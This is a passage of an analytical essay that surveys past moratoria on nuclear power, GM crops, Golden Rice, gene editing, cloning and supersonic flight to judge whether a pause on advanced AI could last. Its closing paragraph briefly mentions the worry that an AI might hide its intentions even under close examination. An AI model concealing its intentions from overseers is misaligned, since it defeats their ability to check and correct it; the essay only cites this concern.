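The largest estimate concerns a different accident, the reactor explosion at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine on 26 April 1986, which spread contamination across Europe. The economists Alexey Makarin, Nancy Qian and Shaoda Wang treated the explosion as a natural experiment because it shocked public opinion everywhere at once and had nothing to do with any other country's demand for power. They compared growth in the number of nuclear plants before and after 1986 in democracies, where voters can punish a government, and in autocracies.

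An earlier version of their work, *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment*, found that growth slowed worldwide, mainly because of longer construction delays in democracies. Those countries then kept older, less safe plants running longer. The slowdown was greater in democracies with large fossil fuel reserves, which the researchers took as a sign that energy companies had influenced policy. Marginal Revolution's *The Unseen Fallout* (2024) describes the later version, which traces how coal and oil interests in the United States and Britain, which stood to gain from public fear, used the disaster to lobby against new reactors.

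The later version puts the shortfall at 389 plants over 38 years, nearly as many reactors as operate in the world today. Each extra plant would have reduced coal burning, and the cleaner air would have saved an average of about 816,000 years of life per plant. Across all 389 plants, that comes to about 318 million years of life lost.

This total is probably too high. It depends on how many plants would have opened without Chernobyl, and utilities had ordered most of the plants that opened in the early 1980s a decade before. In the United States orders had already stopped, so openings were bound to fall sharply around 1990 even without the accident. The comparison with autocracies helps only partly, because demand for electricity also grew more slowly in rich democracies. The figure for each plant assumes that coal would replace nuclear power, which is less likely in a country with plenty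 of gas, and filters have made many coal plants cleaner. But even a tenth of the total, about 32 million years of life, would be far more than most estimates of the harm from Chernobyl's radiation.

### Germany's three months

Germany provides a clearer test because its government closed working reactors on known dates. The country's Green party grew partly out of protests against reactors in the 1970s, and in 2002 a government of Social Democrats and Greens passed a law to phase out nuclear power. In late 2010, Angela Merkel's more conservative government extended the reactors' lives by an average of twelve years.

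On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami caused three meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. Three days later German Chancellor Angela Merkel suspended the extension of reactor lifetimes for three months, and the authorities then took the country's seven oldest reactors offline. An eighth was already shut because of technical faults, and none of the eight restarted. On 27 March Merkel's party lost the state of Baden-Württemberg, which it had governed since 1953, to a coalition led by the Greens. On 30 June parliament voted by 513 to 79 to close every reactor by the end of 2022.

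Germany's three-month nuclear moratorium in 2011 is close to what Bostrom fears, a brief moratorium that becomes a ban. It also fits his view that halts for technical reasons are less likely to last. The government's reactor safety experts reported that May that German plants had better protection against floods and power failures than Fukushima. A separate ethics commission recommended leaving nuclear power within a decade, and the government followed its advice. But the ban restored a policy that Germany had adopted nine years earlier and dropped for only a few months.

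Courts later held that the order closing the Biblis plant had been unlawful, and in 2021 the government agreed to pay four power companies about €2.4 billion in compensation, but no reactor reopened as a result. After Russia cut off most of its gas supplies in 2022, the government let the last three reactors run a few months past the deadline. When they closed on 15 April 2023, a poll for the broadcaster ARD found that 59 per cent of Germans thought the phase-out was wrong. By then the owners had begun to dismantle the older plants and did not want to reopen any. The halt continued after it had lost majority support because the staff, fuel contracts and licences were also gone.

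Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2019), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, estimated what the policy cost. They used machine learning and hourly data on power plant output to predict how each plant would have run if the reactors had stayed open. They measured the effect of the phase-out as the difference between this prediction and what happened, and found that coal plants and imported electricity had mostly replaced the lost nuclear power.

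In that first draft, the cost was about $12 billion a year. More than 70 per cent of it came from about 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution, which implies roughly $7.6 million per death. Jarvis and colleagues published the study in 2022 with a range of €3 billion to €8 billion a year, or roughly €36 to €96 per person in Germany. Deaths still made up most of the cost. The lower published range should replace the often-quoted $12 billion.

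These estimates are more reliable than the one for Chernobyl, because the researchers knew which reactors closed and could observe what replaced them. They are still sensitive to the value placed on a life, particularly as air pollution mostly kills old and sick people. They leave out any boost the phase-out gave to wind and solar power, which would lower the estimated cost, and they end before the 2022 gas crisis, which would raise it. The phase-out also reduced the risk of a nuclear accident, but Jarvis and colleagues conclude that policymakers would have to greatly overestimate that risk to consider the phase-out worth its cost. Someone who fears radiation more than soot could still prefer the policy, but would be accepting more expected deaths.

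### What brought nuclear power back

Several other European countries have reversed a phase-out, usually after a long time. Swedes voted in 1980 to give up nuclear power eventually, and parliament set a date of 2010. Sweden closed two reactors early, kept the rest, and in 2010 allowed new reactors to replace old ones. Belgium passed a phase-out law in 2003 and repealed it in 2025. Italy closed its last reactors by 1990 after a referendum, and voters rejected a return by a large margin in 2011, three months after Fukushima. The Italian government is now trying again to bring nuclear power back.

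AI data centres are a major reason for the nuclear revival in the United States. AP reported in October 2026 that the federal government is lending up to $4.4 billion to restart the closed plants in Michigan, Pennsylvania and Iowa, and that two of the three have contracts to supply data centres. Tom's Hardware's *US restarts three shut-down nuclear reactors to feed AI data centers* lists Microsoft and Google as backers and puts the combined capacity at 2.25 gigawatts. That is under 4 per cent of the new American data-centre capacity forecast for 2028, so the restarts matter more as a sign of changed policy than as a source of power.

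They also show how hard it is to undo a closure. As of that October report, no commercial reactor anywhere was known to have generated electricity again after decommissioning had begun. These three plants closed for economic reasons, and a buyer willing to pay more can reverse such a decision. The share of Americans who favour nuclear power also rose from 44 per cent in 2016 to 61 per cent in 2025, according to Gallup, which makes it easier for politicians to lend the money. But the demand came from companies that wanted electricity, and many of the Americans now fighting data centres presumably don't see that demand as a benefit.

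Distrust can last for a generation even where a plant has run safely. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that people came to associate Chernobyl, and later Fukushima, with corruption, secrecy and decisions made by too few people, problems that a better reactor design does not fix.

### Europe stops approving modified crops

In 1996 British supermarkets began selling cans of tomato paste labeled as genetically modified, and the paste sold well. That March the British government admitted that mad cow disease had probably spread to people, after years of assuring the public that beef was safe. The first American GM soybeans reached Europe that autumn, unlabeled and mixed with ordinary ones. Many Europeans no longer trusted what officials said about food, and they had no way to avoid the beans. By the end of 1999 the supermarkets had withdrawn the tomato paste.

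*Biotech Products WTO Panel Report* (Wüger, 2006) describes how the European Union (EU) stopped approving GM products without passing a law to do so. A company applied to one member state, whose scientists assessed the product. If any other state objected, the question went to a committee of all the states, where approval needed a large weighted majority. If the committee could not agree, the ministers had three months to decide, and after that the European Commission, the EU's executive body, could approve the product itself. Even then, a national authority had to give written consent, and the process as a whole had no time limit.

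A few determined governments could stall an application at almost any of these points. They repeatedly asked companies for more data. In June 1999 Denmark, Greece, France, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would try to suspend new approvals until the EU had rules on labelling and tracing GM ingredients. Austria and Belgium later joined them, according to a chronology in GMWatch's *Commission approves Syngenta's maize* (2004), and together they had enough votes to block any approval. Some products passed every stage, but the national authority still withheld its consent. Six countries also imposed a total of nine bans on individual products that the EU had already approved, though EU scientists found no grounds for them.

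The last approval before the halt came in October 1998, for carnations. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2003. European officials denied that a moratorium existed. In 2006 the WTO's panel found that one had existed in practice from June 1999 to August 2003, and that 24 of the 27 applications it examined had been unduly delayed, according to USTR's *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*. It also ruled against the national bans, because no adequate risk assessment supported them. But its ruling on the general moratorium covered only procedure. ASIL's *The WTO Panel on the EC-Biotech Dispute Releases Its Final Report* explains that the panel's legal reasoning meant it did not have to decide whether the science justified a halt. Citing the case as proof that GM food is safe therefore overstates what the panel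 decided.

The Commission had ended the halt by then. In May 2004, with the labelling rules in place and the ministers deadlocked, it approved imports of Bt11, a sweetcorn made by the Swiss company Syngenta and the first GM food approved since April 1998. A week later Syngenta decided not to sell it. Times Higher Education's *Syngenta decides not to market GM product in the EU after all* (2004) reports that food companies were unwilling to use GM corn and that consumers remained strongly opposed. Stigma alone kept the legally approved product off the shelves.

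For farmers, the block has never really lifted. *Biotechnology and Other New Production Technologies Annual* (Guerrero, 2025) reports that only one GM crop is approved for cultivation in the EU, an insect-resistant maize that Spanish farmers have grown since 1998. Spain has about 95 per cent of the EU's GM crop area. The EU also approved a starch potato in 2010, but its maker soon withdrew it and a court annulled the approval. Since 2015 member states have been able to opt out of growing GM crops without giving a scientific reason, and more than half have done so for all or part of their territory. Europe's GM crop area fell from about 346,000 acres in 2013 to 114,000 in 2023, according to the Non-GMO Report (2024), a trade publication for sellers of non-GM food. The world total in 2023 was around 510 million acres, so Europe had about one acre in every 4,500.

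Europeans still eat meat from animals raised on imported GM feed. In December 2025 the Commission approved or renewed imports of four GM crops. It again had to decide alone because member states had not reached a large enough majority for or against (European Commission, *Commission authorises and renews use of four safe genetically modified crops*, 2025). Governments are as divided as they were in 1999, but when they deadlock, the Commission now approves imports.

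The halt's cost is less clear than its length. CORDIS's *WTO reiterates ruling against EU's de facto GM moratorium* reports that American industry groups put their exporters' losses at about $300 million a year, but those groups wanted compensation or market access. European shoppers lost little they would have noticed, because the first GM crops mainly helped farmers control weeds and insects. Companies lost interest in Europe, and in 2012 the German firm BASF moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to North Carolina.

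European caution about genetically modified (GM) crops could also influence decisions in poorer countries, which may have suffered more from it. In 2002 Zambia refused American GM maize as food aid while about three million of its people were short of food. Its government cited safety, but also feared that GM grain would spread into local fields and that Zambia would then lose its exports to Europe.

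### Golden Rice

The most disputed estimate of such a loss concerns Golden Rice, which the plant scientists Ingo Potrykus and Peter Beyer announced in 2000. They had engineered the rice to make beta-carotene, which colours the grain yellow and which the body turns into vitamin A. The World Health Organization has long estimated that lack of vitamin A blinds hundreds of thousands of children every year, and that about half of them die within a year of losing their sight. Many children with the deficiency live where people eat little besides rice.

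India never approved Golden Rice. Wesseler and Zilberman (2014), in *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition*, asked what could explain that, and they worked backwards from the delay:

1. Approving a new crop is hard to reverse, and a government that waits may learn more about the risks. Waiting therefore has some value even for a crop that looks good.
2. Each year of waiting also has a cost, in illness and death that the crop would have prevented.
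3. A government that keeps waiting must therefore believe that approval carries some further cost, such as environmental harm or the anger of opponents, that is large enough to outweigh the lost benefit.
4. For India, that perceived cost had to be at least $199 million a year for about a decade.

Two economists calculated that objections to Golden Rice would have to be worth at least $199 million a year to make the delay in introducing it rational. They took this figure as a measure of the opposition's power, and estimated that about 1.4 million years of life were lost over the decade. Nobody actually paid the $199 million, but Genetic Literacy Project's *Golden Rice opposition cost $2b and 1.4m 'life years' over 10 years* presented it as an actual cost, and the economists themselves have since written of billions of dollars lost. That conclusion holds only if Golden Rice would have delivered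 the health benefits in their model.

Critics doubt that Golden Rice would have helped India in the 2000s even without opposition. Glenn Davis Stone, an anthropologist, and Dominic Glover argued in 2016 that the rice had not been ready. The first version contained very little beta-carotene. An improved one followed in 2005, but breeders struggled to put the trait into varieties that farmers wanted without losing yield, and in 2014 the developers reported disappointing harvests in Philippine trials. If no good seed existed in the 2000s, opponents can't have deprived India of a decade of benefits. Others point out that vitamin capsules, fortified food and better diets also reduce vitamin A deficiency.

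Wesseler and Zilberman (2016), in *Golden Rice no progress to be seen do we still need it*, answered that the alternatives are likely to be expensive, that regulation clearly delayed the rice, and that in India this was mainly because of opposition. Another crop gives some support to the last point. In 2010 India's environment minister blocked an insect-resistant aubergine that Indian regulators had cleared, and the moratorium outlasted the government that imposed it. Bangladesh approved the same crop in 2013. But political hostility is not evidence that a Golden Rice variety good enough to plant was ready.

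The two explanations also overlap. Eco-Business' *A Golden Rice Opportunity* reports that Greenpeace has called Golden Rice a "failure" because it had made no difference to vitamin A deficiency after almost twenty years of work, and that Potrykus blames the opposition for this. He has a point, since strict rules make each field trial slower and more expensive, and breeders need many trials to fix a problem with yield. In 2013 protesters in the Philippines tore up a trial plot. Still, 1.4 million years of life is best read as what India could have saved if a good variety had been ready early and people had eaten it widely. The true loss up to 2014 was probably much smaller.

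In the Philippines the seed did become ready. In July 2021 the country became the first to approve it for cultivation, and farmers began planting the next year. In April 2024, after farmers' groups and Greenpeace petitioned against the permit, the Court of Appeals revoked it and stopped commercial planting until the government proved the rice safe and met every legal requirement. The judges relied on the precautionary principle, the idea that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to put off protection against serious harm. This halt is easier to blame on opposition than India's, because regulators had approved the crop and farmers were growing it.

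Some work has continued or resumed since. ISAAA's *High-Zinc Rice Achieves High Yield in Ilocos Norte Pilot in the Philippines* (2026) describes a good pilot harvest of "Malusog Rice", the local name for Golden Rice, though the headline refers to a different trait and a pilot is a long way from general sale. Regulators also approved another GM rice, with extra iron and zinc, in April 2026. ISAAA, which promotes these crops, evidently sees the courts as the main remaining obstacle. Its *The Future of Food and Law II* (2026) describes a two-day biotechnology event for Philippine judges, held with an industry association, where speakers argued for GM crops and participants visited a seed plant.

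### Gene editing gets separate rules

Europe has found a way to admit some gene-edited crops without settling the argument over older genetically modified (GM) ones. Gene editing can change a plant's DNA at a chosen point without adding genes from another species. In July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that edited plants fell under the GM law of 2001, so they faced the same slow and uncertain approvals. The Commission concluded in 2021 that the law was unsuitable for them, partly because inspectors could not enforce it. Laboratories often can't tell an edited plant from one that acquired the same mutation by chance.

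The EU adopted new rules on 17 June 2026, and the European Commission says they will apply from 17 July 2028, ten years after the court's ruling. The Commission's *New Genomic Techniques (NGTs)* describes two categories of plants. Plants whose changes could have come about naturally or through ordinary breeding will need only a check that they qualify, and sellers must label the seed but not the food. Plants with more complex changes will stay under the GM law, which requires full risk assessment and labels.

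The EU's exemption for some gene-edited plants has important exclusions. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026), a plant edited to tolerate weedkiller or produce a known insecticide can't use the easier route, however small the change. Nearly all of the older GM crops had one or both of these traits. Plants with genes from unrelated species also stay under the 2001 law, and the lawmakers saw no sign that its requirements for them needed changing. Golden Rice, which carries genes from maize and a bacterium, would therefore not benefit from the exemption. Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti add in *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (2026) that the EU still has no comparable route for edited farm animals or microbes, and that organic farmers may not grow edited plants.

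Opponents still accused the Parliament, in a statement carried by EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026), of having "failed to protect farmers, consumers and breeders". They lost this time partly because supporters could describe the plants as the product of ordinary breeding done faster, and point to drought and to competition from countries that already sell such plants.

### How far the blocks reached, and for how long

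| Activity | Start of the halt | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering reactors in the United States | 1978 | Orders resumed in 2008, two new reactors opened in 2023 and 2024, and owners are trying to restart three closed plants |
| Running reactors in Germany | 2011, complete in 2023 | Still closed |
| New GM imports into the EU | 1998 | Allowed since 2004, each after its own approval |
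| Growing new GM crops in the EU | 1998 | Still blocked in practice, with an easier route for many edited plants from 2028 |
| Growing Golden Rice in the Philippines | 2024 | A reported pilot harvest, but no general sale |

None of these halts covered the world. While American utilities ordered no new reactors, France built most of its present ones, Russia became the leading exporter, and China went from none to nearly sixty. Nuclear plants generated more electricity worldwide in 2024 than in any earlier year, although their share of the total had fallen by about half since the 1990s. Farmers in the Americas and parts of Asia planted GM crops throughout Europe's halt. Opponents could delay a technology, limit its use, and keep it out of some places, but people elsewhere kept the knowledge and improved it, so a country that later reversed its policy could buy the improved technology.

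Within a single country or region, though, the halts were durable. The United States went 30 years without a reactor order, and most European fields have gone 28 years without a new GM crop. Few of the halts eased because opponents admitted a mistake. American nuclear power regained customers when demand for electricity rose. Europe reopened to GM imports under pressure from trading partners, once it had the labelling rules that reluctant governments had asked for. It eased restrictions on gene-edited plants by classing many of them as something other than GM.

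Nuclear power and GM crops support the claim that hostility can stop a technology much better than the claim that it can do so permanently and worldwide. They are also a biased sample, because people remember them as examples of successful opposition, while most technologies that alarmed someone spread anyway. Nobody enforced a global ban on either, so neither case can settle whether one on AI could last. Moratoria on genetic research differed in that scientists imposed them on themselves, and some ended within a year or two.

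## Why do some moratoria end quickly while others last?

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is DNA spliced together from different organisms. They feared that a gut bacterium carrying a new toxin, drug resistance or genes from a tumour virus might escape and spread. No law backed the request, but laboratories complied. Seven months later about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to replace the halt with safety rules that were stricter for riskier experiments. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, imposed such rules on the researchers it funded in June 1976.

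Other halts have lasted for decades. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argues that a pause on AI could last indefinitely. He divides past moratoria into those that governments or scientists soon lifted and those that became indefinite bans. His short cases are recombinant DNA, home genetic tests and "gain-of-function" research, which gives a pathogen new abilities, such as spreading more easily. His lasting cases are above-ground nuclear tests, human cloning and heritable genome editing, which makes changes to an embryo's DNA that its descendants would inherit. The American ban on supersonic airliners over land has also lasted, although the government is now trying to end it.

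| Activity | Start of the halt | Scope | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some recombinant DNA experiments | 1974 | Voluntary, worldwide | Safety rules replaced the halt in 1975 and 1976 |
| Health reports from home DNA tests | 2013 | United States, mainly the company 23andMe | Regulators allowed a first test in 2015 and more from 2017 |
| Gain-of-function research | 2014 | New American federal funding for work on flu, SARS and MERS | Lifted in 2017, but a broader funding ban followed in 2026 |
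| Nuclear tests in the atmosphere | 1958 | United States, Britain and the Soviet Union | Collapsed in 1961, then a treaty in 1963; China held the last such test in 1980 |
| Cloning a baby | 1997 | Laws in dozens of countries | Still in force |
| Starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo | 2015 | Laws in most countries that have a policy | Still in force, with one known breach, in 2018 |
| Civil supersonic flight over land | 1973 | United States | Regulators proposed repeal in 2026 |

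### Halts that collapsed or came back

The three nuclear powers stopped testing their weapons in 1958 without a treaty or inspections. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961, during the crisis over Berlin, and the United States followed two weeks later. The 1963 treaty was a new agreement, and it lasted partly because it covered less than the 1958 halt. It prohibited tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which other countries could detect from a distance, but permitted tests underground because the parties could not agree on inspections. The United States then carried out hundreds of underground tests, the last in 1992. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout but did not stop countries from developing better bombs.

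Gain-of-function research went from a short pause to a ban. The American government announced a funding pause on 17 October 2014, according to NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017). Steenhuysen's *U.S. lifts funding ban on studies that enhance dangerous germs* (2017) reports that the pause followed safety breaches with anthrax and avian flu at federal laboratories. Officials made the end of the pause depend on the health department writing a framework for reviewing risky proposals, and NIH lifted the pause on the day the framework came out, 19 December 2017. Under the framework, independent experts assess safety, benefits and ethics before the department considers a project, according to BioCentury's *Federal funding ban lifted for pathogen research* (2017). The pause was also partial. In Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts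 Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*, NIH's director said the agency had kept funding some of these experiments throughout.

Critics still thought the work too dangerous, and the covid pandemic strengthened their case because some people believed the virus had come from a laboratory. In 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to pause or review such projects. In July 2026 the government banned federal funding for work it classed as dangerous, according to WBAP's *Trump Locks In Federal Funding Ban On Dangerous Gain-Of-Function Research* (2026).

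Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) ("Why new American rules on high-risk pathogen research are controversial") describes the policy, which appears to cover all pathogens, not just those that could cause a pandemic. The policy rules out seven kinds of experiment, including reviving extinct pathogens such as the 1918 flu virus, and bars funding for mirror organisms, which are hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image molecules. Forty projects that officials suspended in 2025 remain suspended, and about half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Restricting privately funded work would take an act of Congress.

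When Barnett wrote in 2023, the gain-of-function pause looked like a moratorium that had ended after three years, but it now looks more like the first stage of a long dispute.

### Cloned and edited babies

The halts on cloning and editing babies have held almost everywhere, even though no world authority enforces them. This makes them better evidence that a worldwide block is possible than the halts on nuclear power and GM crops, which have not held as widely.

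Scottish researchers announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, in February 1997. Within weeks President Clinton barred federal funding for cloning people and asked private laboratories to hold off. A national bioethics commission recommended a ban that Congress would have to review after three to five years. Congress never passed one, because members disagreed about whether it should also cover embryos cloned for research, but dozens of other countries outlawed the cloning of babies. Nobody has credibly shown that a cloned person exists. Cloning remains inefficient and dangerous, so scientists might have avoided cloning people even without the laws. But Chinese researchers announced cloned monkeys in 2018, so cloning a person is probably now possible.

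Chinese researchers reported the first edited human embryos in April 2015. That December, Congress used its annual spending bill to bar the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from considering trials of edited embryos. Congress has renewed the ban every year since, as Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) explains. Françoise Baylis and colleagues counted 75 countries in 2020 that prohibited pregnancies with edited embryos, and none that expressly allowed them. The one known breach came from the Chinese scientist He Jiankui, who announced the birth of edited twins in 2018. A court sentenced him to three years in prison.

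Several leading scientists responded in 2019 by calling for a global moratorium. BioEdge's *Scientists split over value of moratorium on editing the human germline* describes the proposal as an agreement not to approve such pregnancies "unless certain conditions are met", rather than a permanent ban. In May 2025 the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy and two allied organisations asked for a ten-year moratorium. ISCT (2025) cited too little evidence of safety, few patients who would need the technique, and no ethical consensus. The organisations represent scientists and companies that mostly treat patients after birth, and a disaster with edited babies could damage their whole field.

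In August 2026, *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* (Smith and Hunt, 2026) argued against any use of the technique for "at least the next 10 years". Ten years from then is more than a year after the moratorium proposed in 2025 would end. If supporters keep counting ten years from the present, the moratorium will in practice have no end date.

Meanwhile several companies want to bring the technique to patients. Undark names three American startups that had shown interest by 2025. The first, Manhattan Genomics, closed in March 2026 after a dispute between its founders. Co-founder Cathy Tie then started Origin Genomics, which promises to work only in the United States and under independent ethical review. Stein (2026) reported in September, in *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*, that Origin hoped to show that the benefits outweigh the risks. The second, Preventive,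 is backed by Brian Armstrong, head of the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, and has considered working in the United Arab Emirates. The third, Bootstrap Bio, has talked of testing gene editing on adults in a lightly regulated zone of Honduras.

Academic restraint is also weakening. Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology’s future uses* describes an experiment that Dieter Egli's laboratory at Columbia University reported in June 2026. The researchers used base editing, which swaps single letters of DNA without cutting both strands, on embryos not intended for pregnancy. They found no large deletions, but most of the edited embryos were mosaics, meaning cells within the same embryo carried different DNA. Egli's team called clinical use premature. Alexis Komor, a gene-editing specialist in San Diego, said the team may have broken a "gentleman's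 agreement" that had limited such work in American universities. Researchers in China had been using base editing on embryos since 2017.

### What prolongs a halt

A moratorium can last indefinitely if nobody has agreed what would justify lifting it. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973 after complaints about booms from military aircraft, and the ban has lasted 53 years. According to FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), the agency did not object to speed itself, but it permitted no booms because researchers could not identify a level that people on the ground would accept. It justified the ban by the limits of 1970s technology and thought aircraft might one day fly supersonically without an audible boom. It left a procedure for testing such aircraft but set no target for designers to meet. The agency began work on noise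 standards for new supersonic aircraft in 1986, proposed some for take-off and landing in 1990, and withdrew them in 1994 because it wanted more research.

Vague criteria can have a similar effect. If researchers can't tell in advance whether officials will class an experiment as dangerous, some will avoid permitted work too. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter control of dangerous pathogen research, told Huxiu's source that the 2026 policy could be too loose or too strict.

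A moratorium can also last longer when developers bear the burden of proof. A company that wants to edit embryos has to show that the method is safe, but doctors can remove only a few cells from an embryo without destroying it. If the embryo is a mosaic, meaning its cells differ genetically, normal results from those few cells reveal little about the rest. Britain's Royal Society and two American academies wrote in 2020 that a method for checking every cell was "difficult to envision". Krishanu Saha, a biomedical engineer quoted by Scientific American, thinks that real evidence of safety requires births and long follow-up of the children, so even a perfect check would not be enough. The ban forbids those births, so developers can't gather the evidence that would end it. Demanding that evidence may still be right, because a child would bear the harm of a mistake and could pass it on. Barnett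 expects a similar problem with AI, since nobody knows how to prove that a new system is safe.

Stigma makes a moratorium harder to reconsider. A journalist's column republished by the Center for Genetics and Society, a group critical of heritable editing, describes scientists who privately favour a more liberal approach but are too timid to say so in public. Politicians are also cautious. Congress could end the US ban on edited embryos by not renewing it each year, but anyone who lets it lapse risks blame for designer babies. In 2019 a House subcommittee dropped the ban from its spending bill, partly so that the FDA could consider a technique for preventing inherited mitochondrial disease, but the full committee restored it within weeks.

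Over time, the people and firms that could use a technology may disappear. Congress stopped funding an American supersonic airliner in 1971, before the ban on supersonic flights across America. The ban then shrank the market for Concorde, the British and French airliner, which only British Airways and Air France ever operated as a regular part of their fleets. After Concorde retired in 2003, no airline had a supersonic aircraft that it wanted to fly there. In Germany, too, the owners of closed reactors had started dismantling them by the time public opinion changed.

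Few people may want the halt to end. For most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease, doctors can already test several embryos and implant a healthy one. Editing would mainly help couples whose every embryo would inherit the disease. Such couples have fewer than a dozen babies a year in the United States, according to a 2019 estimate covering 19 disorders, cited by Undark. The numbers are larger elsewhere. Perhaps 200 couples in India risk passing on the blood disorder beta thalassemia, and possibly thousands in sub-Saharan Africa risk passing on sickle cell disease, but these couples have little influence over American law.

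Some entrepreneurs therefore look to a larger market. The biologist Max Berry told a 2025 conference in Berkeley that editing embryos to prevent disease offered hardly any benefit, and that most people in the room wanted smarter babies. Experts doubt that editing could do much for a trait as complex as intelligence. If it could, many more parents would have a reason to oppose the ban, but success would also confirm what the ban's supporters fear most.

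### What ends one

Recombinant DNA research resumed because scientists could reduce the risk and test it in stages. The rules agreed after Asilomar matched the most worrying experiments with the most secure laboratories and required weakened bacteria that would struggle to survive outside them. Years of work produced no epidemic, and NIH began relaxing the rules in 1979. Home genetic tests also returned in stages. The FDA told 23andMe in November 2013 to stop selling unapproved health reports, then allowed a test for carriers of a single rare disorder in 2015 and ten reports on disease risk in 2017.

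The scientists at Asilomar were judging the safety of work that many of them wanted to do, and not everyone trusted them. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed a three-month moratorium on the riskier experiments at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and later extended it. A panel of residents with no stake in the research heard both sides and recommended allowing the experiments with additional safeguards. The council lifted the moratorium in February 1977. So an extended moratorium does not always become permanent, at least where someone has the job of reaching a decision.

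The US aviation regulator has proposed a test for supersonic flight over land. It would allow flights that raise air pressure at the ground by no more than 0.11 pounds per square foot. Concorde's boom measured about 2 pounds per square foot, some eighteen times the proposed limit. NASA's experimental X-59 aircraft is meant to soften the boom to a "thump", according to AIN's *FAA Proposes Noise Rule for Supersonic Flight Over Land* (2026). Manufacturers can design an aircraft to meet a numerical limit, and operators can show that it complies, so each flight doesn't need a change in the law.

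Foreign competition helped bring this about. Greenberg Traurig's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight* describes a "global race" for fast civil and military aircraft, and President Trump's order of 6 June 2025 was titled "Leading the World in Supersonic Flight". But even a president who wants to end a moratorium may need years to do it. The order gave the regulator 180 days to repeal the ban, according to PolicyRisk. On 30 June 2026, almost seven months after that deadline, the regulator announced only a proposal. The ban stands until a final rule takes effect, and the noise standards are not due until June 2027.

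Rivalry can also end a moratorium, as it did with nuclear testing in 1961, when each nuclear power feared that the other would gain from testing alone. It has put less pressure on the bans on cloned and gene-edited babies, because a country gains no obvious military or economic advantage from a few such births.

Visible benefits seem to matter more for keeping a technology legal than for ending the initial moratorium. The moratorium on recombinant DNA research had ended before bacteria first produced human insulin in 1978, and patients could not buy that insulin until 1982. But Congress considered more than a dozen bills to regulate the research in 1977 and 1978, and interest in them faded as the feared accidents failed to happen and useful drugs began to look achievable.

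A crisis can raise demand for something people had avoided. Before covid, many ethicists were reluctant to let researchers test a vaccine by deliberately infecting volunteers with a dangerous disease. Britain approved the first such trial for covid in February 2021, though by then regulators had authorised several vaccines. But the pandemic also hardened opposition to gain-of-function research, so a crisis helps a technology only if people see it as part of the solution.

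### How far the pattern can be trusted

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has looked for cases in which people gave up something valuable. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* counts a case only if someone could have expected to gain substantially from a technology but held back because of harms to others or for ethical reasons. The group's *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws on studies of nuclear power, trials that infect volunteers, and geoengineering, which means deliberately altering the climate, for instance by reflecting sunlight. Its *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates the value of geoengineering at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century.

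These cases count against the claim that any sufficiently valuable technology is bound to arrive soon. The incentive to cool the planet may be weaker than the totals suggest, though, because a country that did so would share the benefit with everyone and might be blamed for droughts. The list also can't show how often restraint succeeds, because it includes only technologies that people did not pursue. To estimate that, researchers would also need to count failures, such as the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter, which called for a moratorium that no leading AI company adopted.

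Barnett's examples have a related bias, because people remember moratoria that became famous successes or turned into law. In the short halts among the table's seven cases, scientists or a company were already doing the work and wanted to resume, and a body was responsible for deciding how they could. The lasting halts lacked at least one of these conditions. An end date alone predicted little, since Germany's three-month nuclear moratorium had one and became permanent.

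Seven cases are too few to show that these conditions caused the difference. If a condition unrelated to duration held in three of the seven cases, it would match exactly the three short halts by chance one time in 35. Someone who tried ten such unrelated conditions independently would have about a one-in-four chance of finding at least one perfect match. The cases are also not independent, because cloning and embryo editing share many opponents, laws and moral objections. The match also depends on counting the gain-of-function pause as short. Both conditions held for that pause in 2014, so if the 2026 ban lasts and the whole dispute counts as one long halt, the pattern has an exception.

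## Could a ban on advanced AI last for decades?

In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Barnett used the record of past moratoria to estimate the chance of a long legal block on advanced AI at between 10 and 50 per cent. He counted only restrictions with no fixed or predictable end that would delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years, compared with a world without them. He defined advanced AI as systems that can do nearly all human intellectual work for less than $25 an hour.

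This claim is much weaker than a forecast of a permanent block. If companies would otherwise have built advanced AI by 2030, a ban that ended in 2045 would satisfy it. Barnett also considered the possibility that AI never arrives and did not find it particularly plausible. He gave no calculation for his range, which is so wide that almost any outcome would fit it.

He described three routes to such a delay. Governments could pass a long ban because they feared AI in general, as many have done with human cloning. They could impose a short pause and keep extending it, as Germany did with nuclear power. Or regulators could create a de facto ban through strict requirements, without anyone having to vote for one.

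### Why a pause might drag on

Barnett expected officials to extend a temporary pause by default, partly because developers could not prove a new system safe. Many researchers worry most about an AI that hides its intentions even when people examine it closely. A law might require proof that a system is not doing this, and Barnett doubted that anyone could supply such proof within decades.

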